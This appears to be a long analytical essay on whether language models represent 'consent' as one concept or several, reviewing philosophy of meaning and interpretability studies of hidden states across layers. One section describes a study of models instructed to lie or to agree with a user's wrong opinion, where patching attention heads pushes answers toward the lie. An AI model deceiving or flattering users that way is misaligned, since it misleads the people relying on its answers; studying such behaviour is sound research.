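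In *How many meanings for ‘may’?*, Vetter and Viebahn argue that we should by default treat words like "may" and "can" as polysemous, not merely as context-sensitive words with one meaning each. "Holmes may travel to Paris" can mean that he has permission to go, or that he might go, for all someone knows. On the second reading, context also determines whose knowledge counts. A similar account of "consent" would combine the family and function views. The word might have one sense for permission, whose conditions vary between surgery and cookies, and another for binding agreement, whose conditions vary between a car and a mortgage.

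The answer may also depend on the word. *Are modals polysemous or do they have a single meaning* presents the senses of "may" as clearly distinct and those of "can" as less so. If two similar words can differ this way, a finding about "fairness" or "harm" may not hold for "consent".

### Words without stored meanings

Kaplan and Kratzer assume that speakers store a rule for each word, whereas meaning eliminativists deny that speakers store any word meanings. Grindrod traces one version of eliminativism to the psychologist Douglas Hintzman, who proposed in 1986 that hearers rely only on their memories of earlier uses. In another version, from the philosopher Agustín Rayo, speakers associate each word with a "grab-bag" of memories, mental images and pieces of general knowledge.

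Trott and Bergen describe how reading experiments led the psychologist Jeffrey Elman to a similar position. Readers quickly notice something odd in a sentence about Susan using scissors to cut expensive wood. They also find "the lifeguard saved money" easier to read if the preceding text is about shopping. To explain these effects, a mental dictionary would have to include an endless list of facts such as which tools cut which materials and who saves what. Elman concluded that words have no entries in a mental dictionary. In his view, a word is a cue that changes the reader's mental state within a continuous space of meaning, and the new state also depends on the previous one.

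"Consent" would need an equally long entry to cover who can consent for whom. A nurse can witness a patient's consent but can't give it on the patient's behalf. A parent can usually consent to a child's operation but not to a neighbour's. On Elman's view, readers draw this from what they know about nurses, parents and neighbours, rather than from an entry for "consent".

Hintzman's idea can be written as a weighted average. Let m₁ to mₙ be the remembered uses of "consent", and let sᵢ measure how similar the present context is to the context of use i:

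meaning in this context = (s₁m₁ + s₂m₂ + … + sₙmₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

The formula has no parameter for the domain, so medical uses have similar meanings only because hospital stories resemble one another. Someone reading about consent to a tattoo for the first time would draw mainly on cases of operations and purchases. But someone who had met the word only in hospitals would expect Maya to be able to back out of the car purchase, so this method depends heavily on which cases a person has seen.

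Taken literally, eliminativism doesn't fit language models, because their context-free word vectors already contain information about meaning. Grindrod accepts that this meaning is stored but holds that context can change it without limit.

### The argument from how transformers work

Grindrod says a system implements a theory of meaning if the objects and processes in the theory correspond to those in the system. Grindrod starts with the transformer, the design behind current language models, and infers which theory it implements.

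The argument assumes that transformers interpret sentences, and that a word's interpretation is the vector it has after attention has added information from the context. Grindrod acknowledges that this is controversial. A sceptic can still treat a transformer as a scientific model of an interpreter. Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, for example, shows how segregation could arise, even though it doesn't describe any real city.

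The next premise is that each word enters the network with a fixed vector that is already meaningful. For example, in the language model BERT, the fixed vectors nearest to that of "horse" include those of "dog", "cattle" and "cow". A word's fixed vector has the same number of dimensions as its later vectors in the network, so Grindrod concludes that a word's stored meaning and its meaning in use are the same kind of thing.

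The last premise concerns how context changes the vector. Philosophers use "saturation" for filling a gap in a word's meaning, as when context supplies the speaker that "I" refers to. Modulation is a change that the word's stored meaning doesn't require, as when someone calls a plant's brown leaves "green" because they have been painted green. The design of attention places no limit on which parts of the context matter or how they change a vector, and the change doesn't have to be required by anything in the starting vector. Grindrod therefore counts the changes as modulation, and since every word passes through attention, modulation effectively always happens.

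Grindrod's theory lies between two established positions. Semantic minimalists hold that a sentence has a literal content that doesn't depend on the speaker's intentions. Radical contextualists hold that stored word meanings are not the right kind of thing to be part of what someone says. On Grindrod's theory, stored meanings can be part of what someone says, but only in modified form. "Consent" would have a stored core meaning and an unlimited number of possible readings in a region around it.

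If every use of "consent" has its own content, it could seem impossible for a surgeon and a patient to communicate, since they may not be able to agree on what a form means. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore have made this objection to radical contextualism in general. Grindrod suggests that an artificial system that gave each use of a word its own content, and still had some of the abilities needed for communication, would be evidence against their objection.

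One objection to the theory is that the starting vectors aren't meanings, because they only record which words occur near which others. Grindrod replies that attention produces the later vectors from the starting ones, so anyone who denies meaning to the starting vectors must deny it to the later ones too. This reply isn't convincing, since words have meaning even though they are made from meaningless letters. The neighbours of "horse" are a better answer, because they show directly that the starting vectors group words by meaning.

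Homonyms are a harder problem. The neighbours of "rock" in BERT include "stone" and "boulder" but also "pop" and "punk", so its starting vector lies somewhere between the geological and musical senses. It is odd to call this a core meaning. Grindrod accepts that the theory treats homonyms as if they were polysemous and that this is counterintuitive, but suggests that a vector might somehow encode that its word is ambiguous. Researchers have trained a classifier to recognise ambiguous words from older, context-free word vectors, though this doesn't show that the starting vectors in transformers encode ambiguity too.

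One of Grindrod's own examples raises a further difficulty. The vectors for "Birds" and "fly" in "Birds fly" change if "London is the capital of France" comes first, although "Birds fly" still means the same thing. A word's vector can therefore change without its meaning changing, and the hidden state at "consent" could differ in every text while the part that represents consent stayed the same.

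### Do people divide meanings into senses?

If meaning is simply a position in a continuous space, how easily people move from one use of a word to another should depend only on the distance between the two uses, not on whether a dictionary assigns them to different senses. Trott and Bergen tested this with 104 ordinary English words, 74 polysemous and 30 homonymous.

The researchers wrote four sentences for each word, two for each of its main senses. For "lamb", they used the frame "They liked the … lamb" and filled the gap with words such as "marinated", "roasted" and "friendly". Participants saw two sentences in a row and decided as quickly as possible whether each made sense. The researchers measured how far apart the two uses of "lamb" were by the cosine distance between BERT's vectors for the word, and took the sense boundaries from two dictionaries.

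The first experiment had 180 participants. When both sentences used the same sense, 89.3% of the answers to the second sentence were correct, and correct answers took 1,068 milliseconds on average. When the sense changed, accuracy fell to 79.9% and the time rose to 1,159 milliseconds. The change of sense still had an effect after the researchers controlled for distance, which separately affected response times but not accuracy. A second experiment with 187 participants showed the same pattern after the researchers controlled for how difficult each sentence was when it came first.

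Greater distance slowed people down even when both sentences used the same sense, so a sense isn't a single point. The effect of a boundary between senses wasn't detectably larger for homonyms than for polysemous words.

Trott and Bergen then tested whether the boundaries could simply reflect gaps in the continuous space by trying to predict people's ratings of how related two uses are. BERT's distances alone had a correlation of −0.58 with these ratings. Adjusting the distances differently above and below a cutoff strengthened the correlation only to −0.62 at best. Using the dictionary's boundaries instead of a cutoff strengthened it to −0.77.

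These results count against a purely continuous account of how people understand words. BERT may still represent distinct senses that cosine distance barely reflects. Cosine distance depends on the whole vector, so a sense difference that affects only a few dimensions may hardly change it.

The words in the experiment were not value words, and the method would be difficult to apply to "consent". Trott and Bergen dropped three words, including "magazine", because neither dictionary separated their two uses, as in "glossy magazine" and "sports magazine". "Consent" could have been dropped for the same reason. A researcher could instead compare pairs like "They recorded her surgical consent" and "They recorded her cookie consent", and check whether people slow down more than the distance predicts.

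### How context moves a thousand words

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how context changes hidden states in 23 base models, which are models without the later training that turns them into assistants. The models came from six families and had up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers put about 1,000 words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and into five sentences that framed the word in different ways:

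- the conceptual category of w
- the sensory and perceptual properties of w
- a typical situation involving w
- the feelings and associations evoked by w
- general world knowledge about w

The word always came after the framing, so its hidden state could reflect it. For each word w and framing f, they calculated a displacement, the vector from the word's neutral state to its framed state:

Δ(w, f) = h(w, f) − h(w, neutral)

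The displacements a framing produced differed from word to word in both length and direction, so the framing did not affect every word in the same way. The first principal component, which is the single direction along which the displacements varied most, accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variation in the four models for which Hu and colleagues report this measure.

The words still had some movement in common, which a principal component doesn't measure because it describes variation around the average displacement. Hu and colleagues also measured how far the displacements spread around their average direction. Their figures correspond to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees, whereas unrelated directions in such a large space would be about 90 degrees from any fixed direction. Roughly half of a typical displacement, measured by squared length, therefore lay along the average direction,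 and the rest was specific to the word. Some of the shared movement may come from the wording of the prompts, since the neutral sentence has a colon just before the word and the framed sentences don't.

The word-specific part correlated with two properties of the words. More abstract words moved in more varied directions, with correlations between concreteness and deviation from the average direction of −0.21 to −0.41 across four models and three depths. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. "Consent" is abstract, so we might expect it to deviate more than "carpet", but these correlations are too weak to predict much about any single word.

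Much of the structure was also similar between models. To test this, Hu and colleagues used displacements in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict displacements in three others. They set aside a fifth of the words, and predicted the displacement of each of these in, for example, Llama3.1-8B as

predicted Δ(w) = (s₁Δ(w₁) + s₂Δ(w₂) + …) / (|s₁| + |s₂| + …)

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the remaining words, and their displacements come from Llama. The weight sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the displacements of w and wⱼ in Qwen. If "consent" moved in Qwen much as "permission" and "trust" did, the formula predicts that it moves like them in Llama too. The predictions ranked the words by length of displacement much better than chance. They also pointed towards the correct direction after the researchers subtracted the average displacement. Shuffling the weights brought both results close to zero.

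Models that scored higher on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, generally had displacements more like those of the largest Qwen model. On one measure, this similarity had a correlation of 0.78 with MMLU score and 0.31 with model size, and the correlation with size was not statistically significant. Models may therefore learn how context moves words as they get better at language, although Hu and colleagues caution that better models may also have better training data.

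Another part of the study is closer to the question about "consent" because it followed the same word through many natural contexts. The researchers took 40 words, including "goodness" and "welfare", and collected 100 Wikipedia passages for each. For every word and model, they made a table of how similar the hidden states were between passages. They then compared the tables from different models, using a measure that equals 1 when two tables are identical apart from scale. At corresponding depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7, so the pattern of similarities between uses of a word was largely the same across models. The researchers didn't test whether the uses form separate groups, and the high scores don't settle this, because two models could score high whether they shared four clusters or a continuum.

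Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts are stable in their relations to one another and flexible in how context moves them. Extending this to value words is an inference, based on most of them being abstract. The framings also didn't change a word's sense. For example, "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by consent" doesn't specify whether the consent is to surgery or to website cookies. The prediction test held out words but not contexts, so it doesn't show that anyone can predict how a word will move in a new kind of context.

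### When a function is more than a redescription

Prediction in new contexts matters because every finite set of data has some function that fits it. Suppose a researcher has a hundred texts containing "consent" and the hidden state for each. A table that pairs each text with its hidden state is a function that fits the data perfectly, but it can't predict the hidden state for a new text.

To be informative, the function has to be much shorter than the table and work for contexts the researcher didn't use to find it. Its inputs should also be facts that a person could label by reading the text. Otherwise a researcher could hide the whole table in an input such as "the kind of consent involved".

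The function might be a rule with two yes-or-no inputs: whether the agreed act involves the person's body, and whether the agreement is part of a bargain in which each side promises something. The table lists Maya's four agreements and one new case, a boxer who signs a contract to fight next month and then changes his mind. A court usually won't make him fight, but he may owe the promoter damages.

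| Agreement | Involves the body | Part of a bargain | Can the other side insist after a change of mind? | Does the person owe anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sex | Yes | No | No | No |
| Car purchase | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Analysis of purchases | No | No | No | No |
| Boxing match | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

A family with a selector has to treat the boxing match as one of the kinds of consent it already has. Selecting medical consent implies that the boxer owes nothing, while selecting contractual consent implies that the promoter can make him fight. A blend of the two gives an intermediate answer to both whether the boxer owes anything and whether the promoter can make him fight. The correct rule is that a person owes something if there is a bargain, and the other side can insist on the act only if there is also no involvement of the body.

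The four original agreements aren't enough to find this rule. The rule "the other side can insist if there is a bargain" fits all four equally well but is wrong about the boxer. A study that covers medicine, sex, contract and data protection with one typical case each couldn't distinguish the two rules, however many texts it used.

The views also make different predictions about hidden states. Let b(c) be 1 if the act involves the body and 0 otherwise, and let g(c) be 1 if there is a bargain and 0 otherwise. The simplest function is

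u(c) = u₀ + b(c)p + g(c)q

where u₀, p and q are fixed vectors. The state for the operation is then u₀ + p, for the car purchase u₀ + q, and for the analysis of purchases u₀. It follows that

u(boxing) = u(operation) + u(car) − u(analysis)

These four states are the corners of a parallelogram, with boxing opposite the analysis of purchases. A selector would instead put boxing at the corner for the operation or the car, and a blend would put it on the line between those two corners. A researcher could average the states over many texts of each kind and see which prediction is closest.

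A defender of the family view could respond to a failure by adding a sense for sport. Adding one sense would be reasonable, but clinical trials, surrogacy and film contracts might each need another. A fair comparison would give both views the same number of vectors and test them on kinds of agreement that neither was fitted to.

A defender of the one-variable view could accept the formula and say that u₀ is the consent variable, while p and q represent only the topics of bodies and bargains. A researcher could check this by measuring how the representation of another word, such as "signature", changes between the same texts. If it also shifts by p in texts about operations, the context is adding the same topic information to both words. The function view requires at least part of the change to be specific to "consent". The word-specific displacements that Hu and colleagues found make this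 plausible, but they don't show that "consent" has such a displacement between a text about an operation and a cookie notice.

Predicting the hidden state accurately wouldn't show that the model uses it. To test this, a researcher could compute the boxing state from the other three, patch it in at "consent" in a text that doesn't specify the agreement, and let the model continue from the point where the person changes their mind. If the model wrote that the person could withdraw but owed compensation, it would have combined the two inputs correctly in a case that none of the three original states represents.

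## How the difference between senses develops from layer to layer

When a state is patched into a text at "consent", the choice of layer could determine which view the result supports. In the first layers, the state mostly reflects the word itself, so consent to surgery and consent to cookies look like one variable. By the middle layers, attention has added information about the hospital or the website, and the states may form separate groups. In the last layers, the model is computing its prediction of the next word, so two uses may look alike because similar words follow them, or differ only because "form" is likely after one and "to" after the other.

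Ait Hou and Hwa measured how the influence of the word itself declines with depth. Let S be the average similarity of neuron activity between two sentences. For each layer, they calculated

R = [S(same word, different meaning) − S(different word, same meaning)] / [S(same word, same meaning) − S(different word, different meaning)]

R is 1 if only the word matters and 0 if word and meaning matter equally. R fell from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers of GPT-2. The researchers found that the two effects roughly add up. If they add up exactly, the word accounts for 87% of the combined effect at the start and about 65% at the end. R stayed above zero at every layer of every model they tested.

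### The picture from BERT

Early research on this question mostly used BERT, which reads text in both directions. As Scott and colleagues recount, Kawin Ethayarajh found in 2019 that a word's representations become more context-specific in the upper layers, so it seemed natural to look for senses near the end of the network.

Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, compared human similarity ratings with BERT Large's representations for 28 nouns such as "newspaper", which can mean an organisation or a printed copy. People rated the similarity of two uses of a word from 0 to 1. For polysemous words, the average was 0.89 when the sense was the same and 0.73 when it differed. For homonyms with different meanings, it was 0.17. The cosine similarities in the model's last layer followed the same order (0.79, 0.72 and 0.44), but differed little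 between same-sense and different-sense uses of polysemous words. Cevoli, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Shades of meaning*, likewise found that BERT's representations distinguish unambiguous, polysemous and homonymous words. The senses of "consent" are related, like those of "newspaper" and unlike those of "bank", so we should expect small differences between their representations.

Haber and Poesio also tried GPT-2 but had to leave it out. Their sentences about newspapers all began with "The newspaper", so GPT-2 had the same state at "newspaper" in each of them.

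### Senses move apart and then partly back together

Scott and colleagues followed ambiguous words through the layers of three left-to-right models: GPT-2 small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They used homonyms such as "bank" and words whose senses have diverged over time, such as "mouse" (the animal and the computer device). Depending on the model, the main experiment had 156 to 167 pairs of sentences for homonyms and 86 to 94 for the other words.

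The study didn't test value words as such. "Fair" and "right" appear in the lists, but the pairs contrast a fair decision with a county fair, and a right answer with a right turn. No pair contrasts uses of one value word in two domains, such as consent to surgery and consent to cookies.

At each layer, the researchers took the hidden states at the ambiguous word in both sentences and compared them in three ways. They calculated the cosine distance between the states themselves. They then used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion to an earlier state as if the remaining layers didn't exist. This gives a score for every possible next token, and they calculated the cosine distance between the two sets of scores. Finally, they turned the scores into probabilities P and Q and calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

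D(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ)

This is 0 when both contexts give the same prediction and grows as the predictions differ.

The table shows the cosine distances between states for homonyms and the results of a patching experiment discussed below. The GPT-2 distances are means, and the others are medians.

| Measure and model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, GPT-2 small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
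| Distance, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Distance, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Overlap after patching, GPT-2 small | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| Overlap after patching, Llama-3.2-3B | 28% | 73% | 95% |
| Overlap after patching, Qwen2.5-32B | 23% | 66% | 95% |

In all three models, the senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together. The distance between next-token scores also fell in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, though not in GPT-2. But the KL divergence kept rising. In GPT-2, its mean rose from 2.1 in the early layers to 10.7 in the middle layers and 16.5 in the late layers. Some values for the larger models were infinite, so the researchers ranked them instead, and the ranks rose in the same way. The results for words with drifted senses were almost exactly the same as for homonyms.

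Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still contain the difference between senses, but in a form that cosine distance captures poorly. They overstate the pattern when they write that predictions differed most "precisely where geometric separation between the representations was smallest". In every model, the distances were at least as small in the early layers, and in Qwen the distance rose again to 0.50 in the final layer.

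The researchers kept only sentence pairs with clearly different next-token predictions, which also guaranteed some of the result. This selection can't explain all of it, since most of the 190 candidate pairs for homonyms passed. One pair that passed for all three models is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". These sentences are identical up to "pen", so the states and predictions at that word must be identical too, as with going to the bank for money or for fishing. Either the researchers checked the predictions at a later token or the list contains an error.

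### What the patching experiment adds

To test whether the late-layer states affect the models' predictions, Scott and colleagues patched the state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other. They counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the sentence the state came from. The overlap was about 95% or more in the late layers of all three models, and patching in the opposite direction gave similar figures.

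The paper doesn't specify at which token the researchers read the prediction, but the high overlap in the late layers means that it was the token where they swapped the state. If they had read it at a later word, a swap after the last layer would have had no effect, because no attention step would remain to carry information from "bank" to that word.

Near-total transfer in the last layers is partly a consequence of the method. After the last layer, the model only converts the state at "bank" into probabilities, so a copied state has to give the same prediction as it did in its original sentence. When the state is copied one layer earlier, only one layer remains to bring back information from the rest of the new sentence. The late-layer result confirms that the state contains whatever determines the next token, but that would be true of any word in any sentence.

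The middle layers are more informative. In Llama, a swap there gave an overlap of 73 to 78%, even though many later layers could still draw on the original sentence. The researchers had chosen pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 40% before any swap. However, they copied the whole state, including information about grammar. "Bear" is a noun in "The big brown bear catches salmon well" and a verb in "She could not bear the heavy weight", and that difference alone changes which words can come next.

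A patching experiment on "consent" should measure the model's prediction later in the text. A researcher could swap the hidden state at "consent", one layer at a time, between a story about an operation and one about a car, then check what the model predicts after "She changed her mind, so the other side". The swap could affect that prediction only through attention, so its effect would disappear by the last layer. The layer where the effect starts to fall would show roughly when attention has moved the relevant information from "consent" to later words.

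In a third experiment, the researchers set the hidden states at one layer to zero and measured how much of the difference between senses disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed nearly all the distance between states, and zeroing a late one removed about 5 to 11%. In Llama, zeroing a layer never removed more than about 14% of the distance on average, but it removed 95 to 100% of the difference in predictions. Scott and colleagues found no explanation in the models' designs, since Llama and Qwen share most of the relevant components. Zeroing is also a crude intervention because a hidden state is a running sum, so setting it to zero erases the contributions of all earlier layers too. The experiment shows that the models react differently to damage, but it doesn't identify the layer that determines the sense.

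### How much of the distance comes from the sense?

Two sentences about different kinds of bank also differ in their other words, their grammar and the position of "bank". Scott and colleagues tested the effect of word order in Llama with reordered sentences, like the pair about the cat and the mouse. The median distance for a word that had only moved was 0.113 in the early layers, 0.223 in the middle layers and 0.190 in the late layers. The distances for homonyms were much larger at every layer, so word order can't account for them.

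However, the control distances also rise and then fall. Subtracting them from the homonym distances leaves 0.37 in the early layers, 0.32 in the middle and 0.29 in the late layers, with no peak in the middle. Subtracting medians is rough, but it suggests that the middle-layer peak in Llama may have little to do with senses. The control also doesn't account for differences in the surrounding words, because its two sentences contain the same words. A better control would compare "bank" in two different sentences about money.

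Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, made this comparison. They used 100 English homonyms with ten sentences for each of two meanings. They measured similarity in degrees, as 90 minus the angle between two states, and subtracted the similarity of randomly chosen words from the same sentences. Their disambiguation score is

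D = adjusted similarity within a sense − adjusted similarity between senses

A model that gave every occurrence of "bank" a very different state would have a large distance between senses but a score near zero, because occurrences with the same sense would be just as far apart. The table shows where some of the 21 models had their highest English scores.

| Model | Best layer | Highest score (degrees) |
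|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 of 48 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 of 28 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 of 32 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 of 28 | 14.0 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, a relative of BERT | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |

Llama-3.2-3B, which Scott and colleagues also tested, has its best layer in their early group. This fits the subtraction above better than it fits a peak in the middle. GPT-2 XL scored highest in its last layer, so late reconvergence isn't universal either. DeBERTa may score high partly because it can use the words after the homonym, which the other models in the table can't.

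Other studies also find differences between models. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 on recognising a word's meaning in context and found that its lower layers encode word meaning more strongly than its higher layers. Pamela Rivière, Anne Beatty-Martínez and Sean Trott studied ambiguous Spanish nouns in BERT-type models. At each layer, they compared the distance between the representations of two uses of a noun with people's ratings of how related the uses are. According to Ma and colleagues' summary, the way this distance changed from layer to layer differed between models, depending partly on their size.

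The best layer can change within one model. For Chinese homonyms, Llama-3.1-8B scored highest at layer 24 instead of layer 6, though the score was only 6.7 degrees.

Ma and colleagues also found that homonyms whose meanings belong to different parts of speech, such as "fly" the insect and "fly" the verb, had higher scores than those with two nouns or two verbs. In English, part of speech usually had its greatest effect at an earlier layer than the one with the highest score overall. Hospital texts often use "consent" as a noun ("the patient's consent"), while cookie notices often use it as a verb ("you consent to"). A researcher comparing these texts could find two groups of states in the early layers and mistake a difference in part of speech for a difference between medical and website consent.

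### Why the measures disagree about late layers

Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the vectors being compared, whereas next-token probabilities also depend on their lengths. Suppose only two next tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1 in one context and 1 and 2 in the other. The cosine distance between the two sets of scores is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.46. If every score becomes five times as large, the cosine distance is still 0.2 but the KL divergence is 4.9. The same token remains more likely in each context, but its probability rises from 0.73 to 0.99.

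Hidden states usually get longer as layers add to them, and models normally rescale a state before converting it into probabilities. Scott and colleagues don't mention this rescaling when they describe the logit lens. If they didn't apply it, some of the rise in KL divergence would come from length alone. They report that some late-layer predictions gave nearly all the probability to one token, which is surprising because many words can follow "bank".

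Cosine distance can also fall when the difference between senses stays the same. Suppose the state at "consent" is cb + m in a medical text and cb + w on a website, where b, m and w have length 1 and are at right angles, and the number c measures how strong the shared part is. The distance is then

1 − c²/(c² + 1) = 1/(c² + 1)

If c grows from 1 to 2, the distance falls from 0.5 to 0.2, even though m and w stay the same. A late layer could cause this drop just by adding something that all texts have in common.

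A measure based on the strongest feature may not detect that change. If every text contains b, a sparse autoencoder can represent b in the constant vector it adds to every reconstruction. The strongest feature is then m in the medical text and w on the website, whether c is 1 or 2. This could explain why, in GPT-2 small, the strongest features increasingly distinguished meanings from about layer 6 in PS-Eval, while Scott and colleagues found that cosine distance fell in the last layers.

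The measures can also disagree in the other direction, when the feature for the word is stronger than the features for its senses. Suppose the feature for "consent" has an activation of 2 in both a medical text and a text about websites. A feature for medicine has an activation of 1.5 in the first text only, and a feature for websites has an activation of 1.5 in the second only. If the three features are at right angles to each other, the cosine distance between the texts is 0.36, but the strongest feature is the same in both.

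A probe might find a difference that both measures miss. Ait Hou and Hwa found that fewer than 1% of neurons responded very differently to two senses of a word. A classifier using a group of these neurons identified the sense 91% of the time. That figure is partly circular, because they chose the neurons for this property, but a random group still reached 69%. If hidden states also concentrate sense information in a few dimensions, a measure that combines all the dimensions will mostly reflect other things. Scott and colleagues didn't train probes, and they leave open whether a linear probe could still read the sense in the late layers.

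### Directions that turn between layers

The three views of "consent" concern directions, which can change with depth just as the distance between two states can. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied the direction from false statements to true ones, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated it once with the model instructed to answer honestly and once with it instructed to lie. The two directions were nearly the same up to about layer 9 of 32. The angle between them then grew past 90 degrees until they were almost opposite. The direction from left to right changed similarly when the model had to describe a table from the viewpoint of someone sitting across from the speaker.

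Yang and colleagues measure the change as the largest drop in cosine similarity from a layer in the first half of the model to one in the second half. The maximum possible drop is 2. They test whether each drop is larger than expected by chance by shuffling the labels "true" and "false".

| Task | Average drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Another person's viewpoint | 1.40 | below 0.0001 |
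| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 1.16 | 0.632 |
| Answering without knowing (control) | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

The evidence of rotation is good for lying and viewpoint. For agreeing with a user, the drop was no larger than with shuffled labels, although Yang and colleagues count this task as another example of rotation. In the control task, where they expected no rotation, the drop was larger than with shuffled labels. The largest drop among many pairs of layers is high even for noise, so its size means little without the comparison to shuffled labels.

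"Rotation" suggests that a single representation turns, but two fixed directions could produce the same pattern. Let t be a direction for whether a statement is true and q a direction for whether the model is about to answer "True", with t and q at right angles and of length 1. An honest model answers "True" to true statements, so the difference between true and false statements is t + αq, where α is the strength of the answer at that layer. A lying model gives the opposite answers, so the difference is t − αq. The cosine similarity between the two is

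(1 − α²)/(1 + α²)

This is 1 when α is 0, 0 when α is 1, and −0.8 when α is 3. As the model converges on its answer, the measured direction nearly reverses, even though t and q do not change.

Yang and colleagues' patching results are compatible with this explanation. They copied the output of a few attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention in each layer, from runs where the model lied into runs where it was honest. This shifted the answer towards the lie and also rotated the direction. They conclude that the rotation and the lie probably have a common cause. Heads that determine the answer would be such a cause.

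The same could happen with "consent". Let w be a direction for whether Maya is willing and p one for whether the other side may go ahead, again of length 1 and at right angles. When she changes her mind about the operation, both change, so the states before and after differ by w + αp. When she changes her mind about the car, the seller can still hold her to the sale, so the states differ only by w. The cosine similarity between the two differences is 1/√(1 + α²). In an early layer, where the model hasn't yet computed the consequences and α is 0, the similarity is 1 and the one-variable view looks right. If α reaches 3 in a later layer, the similarity is 0.32, and someone who studied only that layer would probably conclude that medical and contractual consent have separate representations, even though the model would have the same direction for willingness throughout.

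### Following "consent" through the layers

*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that would suit "consent". The method compares one word across Wikipedia articles from different domains, such as "current" in physics, economics and geography, and measures at every layer whether the word's representations form separate groups by domain. The manual reports no results of its own.

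The toolkit uses the silhouette score. For one occurrence of the word, let a be its average distance to the other occurrences in the same domain and b its average distance to those in another domain. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

The score is close to 1 if the domains are well separated and around 0 if they overlap. The manual recommends comparing two domains at a time. With all four domains of "consent" in one calculation, b would be the distance to the nearest other domain, so contract and data protection might both score poorly because they are close to each other, even if both are far from medicine. The manual also advises choosing the source categories before looking at any scores, so that researchers can't pick the ones that give the cleanest separation.

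The method uses an article's domain as a proxy for the word's sense, so it needs a comparison word such as "signature" to control for differences in topic. A researcher would also have to analyze noun and verb uses separately and, with a left-to-right model, choose passages that make the domain clear before the word appears.

A study might find that, at layer 12 of a particular model, medical and contractual uses of "consent" have a silhouette score of 0.3, compared with 0.1 for "signature". Someone could test that claim on new texts. The claim that a model "has two representations of consent" is much harder to test, because the answer could depend on the layer and on whether the uses are compared by silhouette score or by strongest feature.

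## Whether "moral" components respond to the word, the moral content or any judgment

Comparing "consent" with a word like "signature" can show that a difference between hidden states is related to "consent", but not whether the part of the model that produces the difference responds to the word, to consent itself, or to something broader, such as whether anyone has behaved badly. The most careful work on this problem concerns moral judgment in general.

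A language model may continue the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong", and researchers can find attention heads and features that push it toward one or the other. These components could be responding to the prompt's moral content, to the word "morally" or to the request for a judgment of someone's conduct. If every prompt in an experiment has all three properties, the experiment can't show which one the components respond to, so it doesn't justify calling them moral.

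Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote prompts that separate responses to the moral word, to the moral content and to any judgment. They tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Consent was one of the six moral standards in the prompts, along with harm, fairness, honesty, property and loyalty.

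### Separating the content from the word

The prompts come in pairs of short phrases, a better and a worse version that differ in one to three tokens.

| Kind of pair | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | Mocking a crying child … |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | Avoiding the host … |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | Forgetting the tent … |
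| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | Trusting a surprising statistic … |
| Taste | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Hacking the hedges … |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain | The harvest after a season of severe drought |

Liga and colleagues call the pairs about etiquette, prudence, evidence and taste "normative", although moral pairs are normative too. Five people who didn't know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 whose ratings largely matched those categories: 80 moral, 107 normative and 40 descriptive. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the normative ones.

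Each phrase followed two short sentences, one describing a day at the beach as good and the other describing a flat tire as bad. These make a word of praise or blame likely even when nothing else in the prompt does. The prompt ended with either "is morally" or just "is". The model's verdict was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "right" and "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones. Its preference was the difference between its verdicts on the two versions.

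If a component responds to moral content, it should matter more for moral than for normative pairs, whichever way the prompt ends. If it responds to judgments of any kind, it should matter equally for both kinds of pair. If it responds to the word "morally", it should hardly matter when the prompt lacks that word.

### The same heads for every kind of verdict

Liga and colleagues used a separate set of 73 moral and 32 descriptive pairs to find candidate heads. They copied the output of one head at a time from the run on the better version into the run on the worse version, and measured how much the verdict changed. For each model, they selected the ten heads with the largest effects on moral pairs relative to descriptive ones.

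This search can't show that the heads respond specifically to moral content. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on the moral pairs than on the descriptive pairs. But the descriptive pairs ended in phrases like "is typically" and had their own answer words, so the difference could reflect wording rather than content. When Liga and colleagues compared the moral pairs with normative ones that also ended in "is morally", the average effect was almost the same for both (a ratio of 1.03, compared with 2.25 against the descriptive pairs).

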